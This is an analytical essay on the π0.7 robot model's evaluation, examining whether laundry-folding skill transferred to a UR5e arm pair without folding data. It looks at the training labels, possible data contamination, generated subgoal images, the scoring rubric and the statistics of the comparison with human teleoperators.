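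The 15th-percentile rule requires recorded episodes of the task, and there were none of the UR5e pair folding laundry. Unless someone picked the label's value by hand, it must have come from other robots' episodes, most likely those of the light static robots, where it would correspond to 40 seconds. For a 40-second fold on the UR5e pair, the label would have to be 800 steps, which rounds to 1000. Ai and colleagues do not mention converting the value for the UR5e pair.

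Without an adjustment for the UR5e's 20 Hz control rate, a label of 2,000 steps corresponded to a fold that took two and a half times as long as on the source robot. The slower pace may have helped, since slower movements suit heavy arms and leave more time for new camera images if the cloth slips. But the network may not have interpreted the number this way. It could have learned from other UR5e tasks how long 2,000 steps last at 20 Hz, and from the folding data that 2,000 goes with brisk, confident folding on any robot. These two lessons conflict when the UR5e pair folds laundry.

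Running the same fold with labels of 1000, 2000 and 4000 would show how the network resolves the conflict. Ai and colleagues report no such trials and no folding times for the UR5e pair. The value in their illustration may not be the one they used in the tests.

### Experiments with less data and fewer labels

The most direct evidence that the labels and the autonomous runs help comes from two reduced versions of π0.7, one trained without metadata and the other without the autonomous runs from tests. Ai and colleagues compared both with the full model on making espresso, building a box and two laundry tasks, one with T-shirts and shorts and the other with a button-up shirt. The full model did better on all four tasks, most clearly in throughput, the number of successes per hour.

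The full model's advantage in throughput comes partly from how it was run. Someone running it can request a fast episode, whereas the version without metadata has no such setting and works at whatever pace is common in its data. A slower version may therefore have learned to fold just as well. Lower success rates are better evidence that unlabelled mistakes in the training data harm the model.

For laundry, Ai and colleagues also examined how the labels interact with the amount of data. They ranked the human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by fold quality and speed, and formed four training sets:

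- the best 30%
- the best 50%
- the best 80%
- all of the demonstrations

Ai and colleagues trained two models from scratch on each set, one with metadata and one without, for a total of eight. With metadata, performance kept improving as the set grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Without metadata, the larger sets could make the model worse. They show the scores in a chart and describe only the direction of the changes in the text.

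The design suits the question well because each pair of models differs only in the labels. Nearly every episode in the smallest set is good, so the labels there add little information. They become more informative as poorer episodes are added, so one would expect the two models' results to diverge in the larger sets. The experiment does not show which label matters most, because the quality, speed and mistake labels were included or left out together, and the ranking used both quality and speed.

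To test the effect of variety, Ai and colleagues also removed the 20% of their data with the greatest diversity of tasks and trained a new model on the rest. Because having less data could itself hurt performance, they trained a second model with a random 20% removed. They tested both on short tasks for which the company had collected no data, chosen from a group that includes pressing the plunger of a French press and wiping headphones with a cloth. The model without the diverse data did much worse on every task than the second model and the one trained on all the data, though the text again includes no scores.

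Ai and colleagues conclude that π0.7 uses diverse data to carry out new tasks. The random control supports this conclusion because it rules out the amount of data as the explanation. But the most diverse fifth of a dataset is also the most likely to contain near-matches for an unusual test task, such as examples of a robot wiping a different small object. Removing that fifth could hurt performance because the network gets less training in combining many skills, or because it loses a few near-matches. Distinguishing between the two would require finding the near-matches and removing only those.

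None of these experiments included folding on the UR5e pair. The experiment with four training sets tested laundry folding as a familiar task, and the diversity experiment tested new tasks. Labels and variety probably also help with transfer between robots, but how much they contributed to the UR5e result is unknown.

### Looking for cloth in the UR5e data

Near-matches in the training data would weaken the folding result in the same way. If the data had included even one example of the two UR5e arms folding a cloth, even if it was labeled as something else, the network would have had to transfer less from the light robot.

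The company says it collected no folding data with the UR5e pair, but that alone would not exclude training on recordings made elsewhere. When comparing the model with human operators, Ai and colleagues state more broadly that π0.7 did not train on any folding data from the "UR5e platforms". This wording covers recordings made by anyone, and the plural also includes the single-arm UR5e.

The company excluded autonomous runs recorded during generalisation tests from the training data, but this exclusion does not cover teleoperation. Ten human operators teleoperated the UR5e pair to fold shirts for the comparison, and their 30 trials are the sort of data that π0.7 was supposed to lack. If the broader statement about the UR5e platforms is accurate, these trials were excluded too.

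The older π0 data offer a partial check on the claim that the robot model had no folding data for the UR5e. The company's announcement of *π0* names the robot used in each of its first tests. A UR5e cleared tables and bagged groceries, while a light two-armed robot with ARX arms folded shirts. The technical paper on *π0* adds laundry folding on a static pair of arms and on a mobile robot, and bowl stacking on a UR5e, but mentions no cloth task on a UR arm. However, it does not list all 68 tasks or identify the robot that folded towels in a later test.

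The UR5e data probably still included some contact with soft material. *π0* lists picking up a napkin as an example step in clearing a table, and its table-clearing tests used a UR5e. For π0.7, all the data for putting a pouch into a backpack came from the pair of UR5e arms, and the scoring for that task includes a point for grasping the backpack. Most backpacks are made of fabric, so the data probably included examples of these grippers closing on fabric. That experience is useful but falls well short of folding, which requires the robot to lift one edge of a thin sheet from a table, keep it taut between two grippers and lay it down along a line.

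Open datasets are harder to rule out. The training data for π0 included three of them, among them Open X-Embodiment, which has data from 22 robots. Ai and colleagues name DROID as part of the data for π0.7 but not the other open datasets. Neither paper lists the tasks in these collections, so they could include another laboratory's recording of a UR arm handling cloth. According to *π0*, the robots in its open data typically have only one or two cameras and receive 2 to 10 commands per second. Such a recording would resemble the UR5e pair's set-up less closely than the company's own data do.

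Ai and colleagues concede that related skills may be hidden in the data, but argue that this matters little in practice. They say a network that recombines familiar skills saves its users from collecting new data, whether or not each skill was already there, and they regard such "remixing" as the essence of generalisation. The Decoder compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text and make a model look more capable than it is.

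The argument about practice is convincing for a customer who wants folded shirts, but less convincing when the question is what transferred from one robot to another. A network that had already practised with cloth on UR5e arms would need to learn only the order of the folds from the light robot. Without that practice, it would also have to work out how the UR5e's grippers should handle a thin layer of fabric.

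The company could settle much of this by searching its UR5e recordings for cloth, as it searched its data for air fryers. It has reported no such search, although the UR5e is underrepresented in the data, so there would be much less to search.

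## Generated pictures of the next step

Speed and quality labels describe how a fold should go in general, but not where the grippers should grasp a particular shirt. Written instructions rarely specify this either. Ai and colleagues note that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. π0.7 can therefore also receive subgoal images, which a second network generates from the current camera views and a short instruction.

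The company calls this second network a world model. It takes three camera images, the instruction for the current step and the episode metadata, and generates three new images, one for each camera. Unlike many world models, it does not take a particular movement as input and predict the result. The front view best shows where the cloth should end up, and the wrist views best show what the grippers should be doing.

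### An image editor as the starting point

The company followed an approach that Black, Nakamoto and colleagues developed under the name SuSIE in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023). They reasoned that carrying out a task amounts to editing a photograph of the workspace, for example by moving a carrot from beside a plate onto it. They further trained InstructPix2Pix, a network that edits images according to written requests, on 45,000 labelled robot recordings and about 75,000 video clips of people handling objects. A separate network then moved the arm to reproduce the scene in the edited picture. After 20 steps, the image editor generated a new picture.

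Training the editor doesn't require information about how motors move an arm, so it can learn from videos of human hands. Adding those videos raised the success rate from 30% to 50% on two tasks with a plastic bell pepper in a partly unfamiliar scene. When Black and colleagues instead trained the same kind of editor from random parameters, it got the task wrong, produced badly distorted pictures or left the scene unchanged.

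Ai and colleagues started from BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance that can both interpret and generate images (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*). Its 14 billion parameters are split into two halves, one for understanding text and images and the other for producing images. The halves exchange information at every layer, but each token passes through only one of them, so 7 billion parameters are active at a time. BAGEL also has two image encoders. One captures what a picture contains, for example that a patch of blue is a sleeve, while the other preserves fine detail such as the sleeve's wrinkles. The training data included 45 million samples that combine video and text, and Deng and colleagues list predicting future frames among the model's abilities.

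To adapt BAGEL to robots, Ai and colleagues used recordings that annotators had divided into steps, each with a written label. For any moment within a step, the correct answer is the set of camera frames from the end of that step. In simplified notation, the objective is:

- minimise, over ψ, the average of L(G\*, gψ(O, s, m))

Here O stands for the current camera views, s for the instruction, m for the metadata and G\* for the real frames at the end of the step. gψ is the generator with parameters ψ. L is the flow-matching error, the same kind of error that trains the action expert, so the generator also starts from noise but turns it into pictures instead of movements. (The paper prints "max" in front of this formula, but training has to make an error smaller.)

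The generator's training data came from robot recordings and first-person human video with especially good step labels. Ai and colleagues found that the timing of the labels strongly affected the pictures. The last frame of a step is the target, so if an annotator ends "fold the left side inwards" two seconds late, the target may show the grippers already reaching for the next fold. The company also mixed in public image-editing and video datasets to preserve BAGEL's general knowledge.

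The generator presumably had no images of UR5e arms folding laundry either, since the company had no such recordings. To draw one, it has to combine folds from other robots, and perhaps from human video, with UR5e arms from other tasks. The current camera view makes this easier because it already shows the arms, so the generator only has to change their position and reshape the shirt.

### Learning to act on a picture

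A goal picture makes it easier to predict the next movement. Without one, the network has to allow for every sensible next state of the scene. The probability of a chunk of commands A can be written as a sum over possible pictures G:

- π(A | O, s) = Σ p(G | O, s) × π(A | O, s, G)

The first factor is the probability that the scene will come to look like G, and the second is the probability of each movement given that it does. Suppose again that half the operators fold the left sleeve first and half the right. Once a picture shows the left sleeve folded with a gripper at its edge, only movements towards the left sleeve remain plausible. With the picture given, the model only has to learn the second factor. Ai and colleagues describe this as essentially an "inverse dynamics" problem, which means inferring the movement that leads from one state to another. Even with the picture, the arm can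 take different paths and move at different speeds.

The π0.7 paper reports that the model trained significantly faster with subgoal images and gives this as the reason for including them in only 25% of training examples. It doesn't explain the link, but a model that always had a subgoal image would get little practice in working out the next step from text.

Most of these pictures don't need a generator during training, because the recording already contains the future. Ai and colleagues choose the real frames by two rules:

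- with a probability of 25%, they take the frames from the end of the current step, which is also what the generator learns to draw
- with a probability of 75%, they take frames from a random moment between 0 and 4 seconds ahead

The second rule trains π0.7 on goals at many distances in time, including very near ones. On the UR5e pair, where a chunk covers 2.5 seconds, the pictured moment falls within the chunk in at least 47% of these examples (0.75 × 2.5 / 4). On the light robot, where a chunk covers one second, it does so in at least 19%. In these cases, the network has to predict a movement that passes through a known point.

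A slightly blurred gripper or a sleeve of the wrong length in a generated picture could mislead a network trained only on real frames. Ai and colleagues therefore also had the generator draw many pictures for recorded situations, and added training examples in which these pictures replace the real future frames. The commands in these examples come from the recording, so if the drawn gripper holds the hem a little to the left of where the real one did, the correct answer is still the real movement. This probably teaches π0.7 to treat a picture as approximate.

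In *GHIL-Glue*, Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) measured how much such flaws can matter. SuSIE completed an average of 2.94 instructions in a simulated test with chains of five. They then retrained the network that moves the arm, varying the colour, brightness and cropping of the goal picture independently of the current view, to make it less sensitive to differences in appearance. The average rose to 3.51. The company's remedy is more direct because it exposes π0.7 to the generator's actual flaws, but Ai and colleagues don't report how much it helped.

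### One fold on the UR5e pair

Suppose a shirt lies flat on the table and the first instruction is "fold the left side inwards". The instruction can come from a person or from another network with the same design as π0.7. The generator produces a picture of the left side folded over, with the grippers at its edge. π0.7 compares this picture with the current views and predicts a chunk of commands.

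The table covers the process into the second fold. The instruction change at 9 seconds is a made-up example, and the other times leave out the roughly tenth of a second that π0.7 takes to make a prediction.

| Time | Image generator | UR5e arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts the first picture | Wait |
| 1.25 s | Finishes the first picture | Start folding the left side |
| 5.25 s | Starts a second picture from new camera views, because 4 seconds have passed | Keep moving, guided by the first picture |
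| 6.5 s | Finishes the second picture, which shows the same fold adjusted to how the shirt now lies | Switch to the second picture at the next prediction |
| 9 s | Starts a third picture, because the instruction is now "fold the right side inwards" | Keep moving, with the new instruction and the old picture |
| 10.25 s | Finishes the third picture | Have a picture of the right fold to follow |

π0.7 uses the latest picture available, so after the first one the arms never have to wait for the generator. Ai and colleagues call this strategy "naive", and it has two weaknesses. First, a picture can be well out of date by the time its replacement arrives. The first one in the table is based on camera views that are 6.5 seconds old by then, and the shirt may have slipped in the meantime. Second, for 1.25 seconds after the instruction changes, π0.7 is still using the picture for the previous step.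 This may do little harm in folding, because a picture of the finished left side looks much like the scene in front of the cameras, but the arms might hesitate.

Ai and colleagues don't state how finely they divided shirt folding into steps. If the only instruction was "fold the shirt", every picture would show the finished result instead of the next fold. SuSIE's results suggest that such pictures would be less useful. Black and colleagues compared SuSIE with a similar network that received a real photograph of the completed task. On the two bell pepper tasks, SuSIE succeeded in 50% of trials and the other network in 5%. The other network repeatedly failed to grasp the pepper, a step that SuSIE's pictures of intermediate states helped the arm complete.

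### What the pictures cost

The generator turns noise into a finished set of pictures in 25 steps of about 50 milliseconds each, while the action expert takes only five steps. Each generator step also applies guidance, the exaggeration technique that π0.7 uses for its metadata, to both the instruction and the current images.

The pictures are also large. Each camera view becomes a grid of 32 by 24 patches, or 768 tokens. The generator works with three versions of each view: the current image from each of the two encoders, and the new image being generated. For three cameras this comes to 6,912 tokens, out of nearly 10,000 in total by Ai and colleagues' count. To cut the time to 1.25 seconds, they split the work across four H100 processors, reduced the numbers in the large calculations to 8 bits and used a faster method for the attention layers. π0.7 itself needs another H100, so a robot that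 uses generated pictures needs at least five. The generator, which Ai and colleagues call "lightweight", has nearly three times as many parameters as π0.7.

A smaller generator can be much faster. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one with 1.6 billion parameters for *ForeAct*, a similar system. It draws a picture in 0.33 seconds on a single H100, using eight generation steps, but only for the robot's head camera. Their results also support using pictures to guide a robot. On 11 real tasks, π0 scored an average of 46.5% with the overall instruction alone, 57.1% when a language model broke the task into written steps, and 87.4% with both written steps and pictures. The tests used one type of robot, on which the researchers had also collected training data, so they don't show whether pictures help to move a skill to another robot.

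### The "visual analogy" explanation

Ai and colleagues measured significantly better folding on the UR5e pair when π0.7 had generated pictures than when it did not. Their explanation is that the generator can construct "visual analogies" between the source and target robots. It draws grasps and cloth shapes that would be reasonable for the UR5e, and π0.7 uses them as a hint when it chooses its movements.

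The explanation is plausible because a picture contains no joint angles. A half-folded shirt looks much the same whichever robot folded it, so the generator can learn the shirt's shape from the light robot's recordings and learn how the UR5e's grippers look when they close on something from other tasks. If it combines the two well, π0.7 only has to move the UR5e arms into the pictured position, which it was trained to do on every other UR5e task. SuSIE's tests also fit this explanation. Invented objects in the background of a picture did little harm, so Black and colleagues suggested that the network mainly attended to the gripper's position and the target object.

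Still, nobody has shown that the pictures of the UR5e contained better grasps, or that the arms copied them. The pictures might instead have helped by showing which part of the shirt to fold next, and that would help on any robot. A simple check would be to measure whether the gain is much larger on the UR5e pair than on the light robot. If it were, the analogy explanation would be more convincing. Another check would be to train π0.7 to accept pictures that show only the cloth, without the arms, and then test it with them. If most of the gain remained, the drawn grasps could not be the main reason for it.

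Goal pictures often help a robot identify the right object, but that benefit probably matters less for folding. When Zhang and colleagues asked a robot to pick one of five tools, π0 scored 20% with the tool's name, 46.8% with a description of its location and 93.4% with a picture. Much of the difficulty was evidently finding the right tool. A lone T-shirt on a table is hard to confuse with anything else, so any gain in folding has to come mainly from details such as the fold line, the order of the folds or the grasp.

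π0.7 performed about equally well with and without generated pictures on short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan or wiping headphones. These tasks may need little information beyond the instruction, whereas folding requires two grippers to be in the right places on a hem at the same time.

### Moving food from the microwave to the fridge

A test called "Reverse Fridge to Microwave" provides evidence that pictures can change what a robot does. The company had collected data of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the reverse. The test required the robot to move a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge. It could earn six points, one each for opening and closing the microwave, opening and closing the fridge, taking the plate out, and putting it in the fridge.

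This is difficult because a network can learn to ignore the instruction. If every recording made in front of a fridge and a microwave shows the same sequence, the network can predict the movements from the images alone. Ai and colleagues found that generated pictures were "critical for success" on this task, though they show the scores only in a chart. On a related test, in which the robot had to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, they say π0.7 did better than earlier models because it follows language better.

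The π0.7 researchers attribute the microwave result to BAGEL's training on web images. A model that has learned to edit all kinds of pictures can draw a plate in a fridge even if no robot has put one there. The picture then gives π0.7 a visible goal that conflicts with its usual behavior. The difference between the scores supports the claim that the pictures mattered, but the test did not isolate the effect of the web training, which would require a comparison with a generator that lacked it.

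The result is only indirect evidence about folding, since it concerns a new order of actions and not a new combination of task and robot. But it suggests another explanation for the folding gain. In π0.7's training data, views of the UR5e pair always came with tasks other than folding, such as packing a backpack. The network may therefore have tended toward those tasks here too, and a picture of a half-folded shirt would counteract that tendency. The picture could do this without showing a particularly good UR5e grasp.

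### When the picture is wrong

A picture that can override a habit can also lead the arms away from the correct movement. In an example from *GHIL-Glue*, SuSIE had to put a red bell pepper in a bowl. Partway through, the generator drew a picture that didn't bring the pepper any closer to the bowl, and the robot hesitated and dropped it. Hatch and colleagues found that such errors can compound. Each new picture starts from the scene that the last one helped to create, so one bad picture makes the next more likely to be wrong.

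Sometimes the picture shows the wrong object or task. *Grounding Video Models to Actions through Goal Conditioned Exploration* (2024) describes a generated video in which a white mug turned into a chocolate pudding. In another, the instruction was to put the white mug on a plate, but the video showed a red mug. A robot that follows such a video accurately still can't complete the task.

For a shirt, the generator is more likely to make smaller errors. It might place the fold a few centimetres too far in, or draw a gripper holding one layer of cloth instead of two. It might also draw a position that the UR5e can't reach. Black and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in SuSIE, whose generator has no information about what the network controlling the arm can do. The company also trained its generator separately from π0.7, so the generator probably has the same weakness. Its three views could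 also be inconsistent, with a gripper touching the hem in the front view but missing it in the wrist view.

π0.7 has some protection. It still receives the written instruction and current camera images, and it has practised with flawed pictures. A new picture also replaces a bad one after at most 5.25 seconds. But the UR5e pair carries out 105 commands in that time, which is long enough to pull a fold crooked.

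Hatch and colleagues also added a network that picks the most promising of four to eight candidate pictures. This network and the more varied training images together raised SuSIE's successes on a real robot from 65 to 84 out of 120 trials. Ai and colleagues don't mention such a filter. Their generator already occupies four H100s for more than a second, so generating several candidates would take a lot of computation.

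Physical Intelligence also doesn't report how often the generator drew a wrong picture during the UR5e trials. Zhang and colleagues had people judge 50 pictures that their own generator made for unfamiliar tasks or surroundings, and found that 88% followed the instruction and showed a correct step towards completing the task. Physical Intelligence could do the same with its pictures of UR5e arms folding shirts, and could compare each drawn grasp with the one the arms then made.

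## The folding test and the comparison with human operators

Each trial of the shirt test began with one T-shirt lying flat on the table, and the two UR5e arms had to fold it three times within a time limit. Ai and colleagues awarded up to six points per trial, and the 80% success rate is the share of trials that earned all six.

### Scoring a folded shirt

Half of the points are for making the folds, and the other half are for the finished result:

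- 1 point for the first fold, if both arms grasp the cloth and the folded edge ends up within 5 inches (12.7 cm) of the intended line
- 1 point for the second fold, on the same terms
- 1 point for the final fold, if the right arm completes it and the edge is again within 5 inches
- 0 to 3 points for the quality of the finished fold

Task progress is the share of the six possible points that a trial earns, averaged over all trials. A shirt with all three folds in place and a quality score of 2 earns five points, or 83%, but still counts as a failure. With a quality score of 0, the same three folds earn 50%. If the cloth slips away for good after the first fold, the trial earns 17%.

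The 5-inch (13 cm) tolerance is generous. The body of an adult T-shirt is roughly 50 cm wide, so an edge can be off by about a quarter of that width and the fold still gets the point. The fold points therefore mainly show that the arms grasped the cloth and moved it to about the right place, and the quality score is needed to distinguish a neat shirt from a sloppy one.

An attempt counts as a success only if it gets the top quality score, so the 80% success rate depends on how strictly the scorers gave that score. They compared each finished shirt with a chart of folded states, which Ai and colleagues mention but do not reproduce. Ai and colleagues also don't say who did the scoring, or whether the scorers knew if a person or the network had folded the shirt. These omissions matter more than they would for a task like closing a microwave door, because a scorer who is unsure whether a fold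 deserves a 2 or a 3 is deciding between failure and success.

The rubric also requires the robot to use both arms for the first two folds and its right arm for the last. A robot that made the last fold just as neatly with its left arm would apparently lose a point and therefore not be counted as successful. The test thus left π0.7 little room to find a different way of folding on the two UR5e arms, though it could and did use a different grasp.

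### The usual laundry test

Physical Intelligence has a harder test for laundry folding as a familiar task, on robots for which it does have folding data.

| | Shirt test on the UR5e pair | Usual laundry test |
|---|---|---|
| Folding data for this robot | None | Yes |
| Garment | One T-shirt | One T-shirt or pair of shorts; one button-up shirt in the hardest version |
| Start | Flat on the table | In a laundry basket |
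| Required result | Folded | Folded and stacked on other laundry |
| Scoring | Six points, all needed for success | Success or failure |
| Second measure | Task progress | Successes per hour |

The UR5e trials left out the untangling that a basket of laundry requires. A flat shirt also looks much the same every time, so the network has fewer situations to handle. The UR5e result can't be compared with scores from the usual test because the robot and the task both differ.

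Ai and colleagues give rough success rates of over 90% on many familiar tasks and 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. The shirt result is at the top of the second range, but π0.7 still failed at least twice as often as it does on many familiar tasks. This comparison may understate how much changing robots lowers success, because the familiar tasks include long ones such as making espresso. On flat shirts, the company's first general model already had near-perfect success with robots it had folding data for.

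The UR5e test measured only fold quality, and only on T-shirts. Ai and colleagues don't say how many different T-shirts they used. The laundry-folding company that works with Physical Intelligence also judges new models by the time per garment and by how often its remote staff have to step in, and it folds long-sleeved shirts, shorts and pants in many sizes and fabrics.

### Towels and earlier models

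π0.7 also folded towels with the UR5e pair. A towel is the easier object in one respect, because it is a plain rectangle without sleeves or a collar. But the list of scoring rubrics has no entry for towel folding, so it isn't clear what counted as a folded towel or how many folds it needed. The human operators folded only shirts, which leaves the towel result without a human comparison as well.

Ai and colleagues ran both folding tasks with four set-ups: the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6, π0.7 alone, and π0.7 with generated subgoal images, which they call π0.7 (GC). They present the scores in a bar chart and give numbers in the text only for π0.7 (GC) on shirts. They also report that π0.7 did significantly better than the earlier models when the two robots differed greatly, and that the subgoal images improved its folding further.

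The comparison with π0.5 and π0.6 shows that the company's models got better at this kind of transfer, but not why, because π0.7 differs from them in several ways, including its memory of earlier camera frames, performance labels and training data. Ai and colleagues found that switching the older models from joint to gripper commands made little difference on towels and shirts.

The comparison between π0.7 and π0.7 (GC) is cleaner, because the network and its parameters are the same and only the prompt changes. The size of the gain is less clear. Ai and colleagues call it significant but don't name a statistical test. If they ran 30 trials of each version and π0.7 (GC) succeeded in 24, the version without pictures would have had to succeed in about 16 or fewer for the difference in success rates to be significant on a standard test. If they ran 15 trials of each and π0.7 (GC) succeeded in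 12, the other version would have had to succeed in about 6 or fewer.

### Ten operators on an unfamiliar combination

Ai and colleagues had people do the same test by teleoperation, because a score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the UR5e pair is to use. The network would be well behind if a skilled person could fold every shirt with these arms, but if that person also failed one time in five, some of the failures could come from the heavy arms and imprecise grippers.

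The researchers recruited ten operators from the top 2% of the company's operators by experience, which implies that the company had records for about 500 operators or more. The ten averaged 375 hours of teleoperation across all robots, or a little over nine 40-hour weeks. That is a lot for such a new occupation, but much less practice than one would expect of an expert surgeon or pianist.

The company matched the operators' experience to π0.7's. Both knew how to fold on another robot, but neither had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. The operators had extensive experience with the light static robot, and in the web announcement Ai and colleagues say that they had collected the folding data on it. π0.7 had learned some of its folding by imitating people from this group. The paper plots the operators' hours on the UR5e pair separately, which suggests that at least some had used it for other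 tasks.

Each operator made three attempts, for a planned total of 30, with no practice beforehand. The shirt started flat, and the time limit and scoring were the same as for the network. Ai and colleagues told the operators to aim for success, the measure they would report. This instruction matters because people who normally record training data may be used to working quickly, and a hurried fold could have kept them from getting the top quality score.

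The operators succeeded in 80.6% of trials and averaged 90.9% task progress. π0.7 (GC) succeeded in 80% and averaged 85.6%.

### What happened in the failed trials

The success rates are almost identical, but the operators' task progress is 5.3 percentage points higher. All of that difference has to come from the failed trials, because every success earns 100%. The average progress in failed trials, f, follows from

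- task progress = success rate × 100% + (1 − success rate) × f

π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts and earned 85.6% of the available points on average. Counting each success as full points, its failed attempts averaged 28%, or 1.7 of the six points. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts and earned 90.9% of the points on average, so their failed attempts averaged 53%, or 3.2 points, nearly twice as many as π0.7's.

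A shirt earns half marks if all three folds are in place but the result looks bad. One would expect an average of 1.7 points if the arms often lost the shirt after one or two folds. The difference would matter in a laundry, because a person can quickly straighten a badly folded shirt but has to start again on one that the robot has dragged into a heap.

However, the averages don't prove that the failures looked like this. Three failed trials worth 1, 2 and 2 points have the same average as one near miss worth 5 points and two trials worth 0. Publishing either the points for each trial or a short description of each failure would settle the question.

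Ai and colleagues don't state how many trials π0.7 (GC) ran, but the percentages narrow down the number. It must be a multiple of five for exactly 80% of trials to succeed. If the scorers gave only whole points, the only numbers up to 40 that fit are 15, with 77 of 90 points (85.6%), and 30, with 154 of 180. Ten trials don't fit because the total would be out of 60, and the nearest possible averages are 85.0% and 86.7%.

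The operators' reported 80.6% success rate and 90.9% progress don't match the stated 30 trials. With 30 trials, 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%, while 163 of 180 progress points would give 90.6% and 164 would give 91.1%. Both reported figures fit 31 trials, with 25 successes and 169 of 186 points. Someone probably made an extra attempt that stayed in the results. The discrepancy has almost no effect on the comparison.

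| | π0.7 (GC) | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80.6% |
| Task progress | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Stated number of trials | None | 30 |
| Number that fits the percentages | 15 or 30 | 31 |
| Successes | 12 or 24 | 25 |
| Average points in failed trials | 1.7 of 6 | 3.2 of 6 |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 55–93% (15 trials) or 63–90% (30 trials) | 64–91% |

If π0.7 had only 15 trials, its average for failed trials comes from three shirts. Scoring one of them at 5 points instead of 0 would raise that average from 28% to 56%, slightly above the operators' average.

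### How precise the 80% is

The last row of the table gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a success rate from a small number of trials. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, they follow from

- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 24 successes in 30 trials, the interval is centred on 76.6% and extends 13.9 percentage points either way. The true success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of similar trials, could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%, so the robot might fail on anywhere from a tenth to more than a third of shirts.

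The difference between the operators and π0.7 is even less certain, because both rates are uncertain. Newcombe's method, a common way to combine the two intervals, puts the operators' true advantage between −19 and +21 percentage points if π0.7 ran 30 trials, and between −21 and +28 if it ran 15. The data are therefore compatible with equal skill or with a sizable lead for either side.

The 5.3-point gap in task progress is no more certain. Even if the failed trials on each side had all earned the same score as one another, the gap would have a standard error of about 6 points with 30 trials for π0.7, and about 8 with 15. Chance alone often produces gaps of that size. These numbers are not enough to conclude that the operators were better, or that the two were equal.

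These calculations treat every trial as independent, which makes the human results look more precise than they are. Each operator made three attempts in a row, and someone who struggles with the UR5e's inertia on the first shirt will probably struggle on the second. If the results of one operator's trials had a correlation of 0.3, the 30 trials would contain about as much information as 19 independent ones (30 / 1.6). The network's trials all come from one trained model, so the interval doesn't cover how much the result would change if the company trained π0.7 again.

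More trials would fix most of this. Measuring the difference between two success rates near 80% to within 10 percentage points would take about 120 trials each for the network and the human operators. At two minutes per trial, the network's trials would take about four hours.

Such details are often missing in this field. In a Chinese news report from July, IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), Tony Zhao, the head of the US start-up Sunday Robotics, complains that outsiders often can't tell how many attempts lie behind a robot demonstration or what the conditions were. His company reported a folding success rate above 99% in unfamiliar homes with its own wheeled robot. The training data came partly from people wearing gloves that closely match the robot's hands, so the physical difference between the data source and the robot was much smaller than in π0.7's case. Sunday's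 result means that 80% is no longer high for robot folding in general, but it doesn't show how well a robot can fold with data from a very different body.

The π0.7 paper meets Zhao's standard fairly well. It states how the shirt began, what earned each point and what the operators had done before. The main omissions are the number of trials for the network and the length of the time limit.

### What "matches" can mean

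The company's web announcement says that the network's success rate matches that of the operators, which is true of the observed rates. A caption in the paper says that task progress also matches, although it was 85.6% for the network and 90.9% for the operators. Elsewhere the paper calls the network's performance "comparable" or "competitive", which fits the evidence best.

The operators were experts on the light robot, and this test was outside their expertise. Their 80.6% success rate measures how well a person, a remote interface and a pair of arms worked together. Almost anyone can fold a flat T-shirt by hand, so most of the operators' failures presumably came from having to do it through a robot. π0.7 sends its commands straight to the arms' controllers, without that interface. The result therefore shows that the network controlled these arms about as successfully as experienced people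 did at the start, but it is weak evidence of whether the network folds as well as a person.

The company describes the operators' trials as first or initial attempts, but by the second and third trials each operator had already tried the same shirt-folding task on the same arms. People usually improve quickly at this stage. Suppose that seven of the ten operators succeeded on the first trial, eight on the second and nine on the third. Their overall success rate would be 80%, but the network would have done better than they did on the first trial and worse than they did on the third. Ai and colleagues report only the overall figures, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened.

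π0.7 could not learn in this way, because its parameters stayed fixed and its memory reaches back only a few seconds. Its developers could, though. They had a choice of three strengths for the guidance that exaggerates the effect of the performance labels, and of carrying out 15 or 25 steps from each action chunk. They could also run the network with or without pictures. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the settings for the shirt test. If they tried several on the UR5e pair first, the network had a kind of warm-up that the operators did not.

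Choosing the better of two versions after seeing the results can also inflate a score. If π0.7 had a true success rate of 80% both with and without pictures, and each version ran 30 trials, the higher of the two scores would average about 84%. The bias is probably smaller here, because the pictures seem to have made a real difference.

The comparison is still fair overall. The operators and the network had similar gaps in their experience, which is an unusually careful match, and both were tested with the same shirts, scoring and time limit. The human result rules out the idea that the robot is easy to use and that 80% is therefore a poor score. It also gives some reason to think the arms caused part of the network's failures, though people and networks may well fail for different reasons.

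### Why the company chose this comparison

Ai and colleagues ran the human study because they regard experienced operators as the strongest possible baseline for π0.7 on this robot. They also wanted to show that the two UR5e arms are hard to teleoperate precisely, which makes folding demonstrations difficult to collect. A model that can already fold on such a robot could record new demonstrations by itself.

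The operators were a strong baseline, but they would almost certainly have done better after a day of practice. A company collecting folding data on the UR5e pair would let its staff practise before recording, so performance after practice is the relevant measure of whether teleoperation is practical.

The evidence only partly supports the second reason. Skilled people failed about one time in five, which supports the claim that the arms are awkward. But they also got a perfect score about four times in five without any practice, so collecting good demonstrations was clearly possible. The effort required depends on how long each fold took and how tiring the work was, and the study reports neither.

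### The comparisons that are missing

Testing the same ten people on the light robot would show how much of their failure rate was due to the UR5e pair. If they succeeded almost every time there, the arms would account for most of their failures on the UR5e. If they succeeded in 85% of trials, the strict quality score would be the more likely cause. Running π0.7 through the same flat-shirt test on the light robot would make it possible to compare how much the operators' and the network's success rates dropped between robots. For example, if the operators fell from 98% to 81% and the network from 98% to 80%, the change of robot would have lowered both rates by about the same amount.

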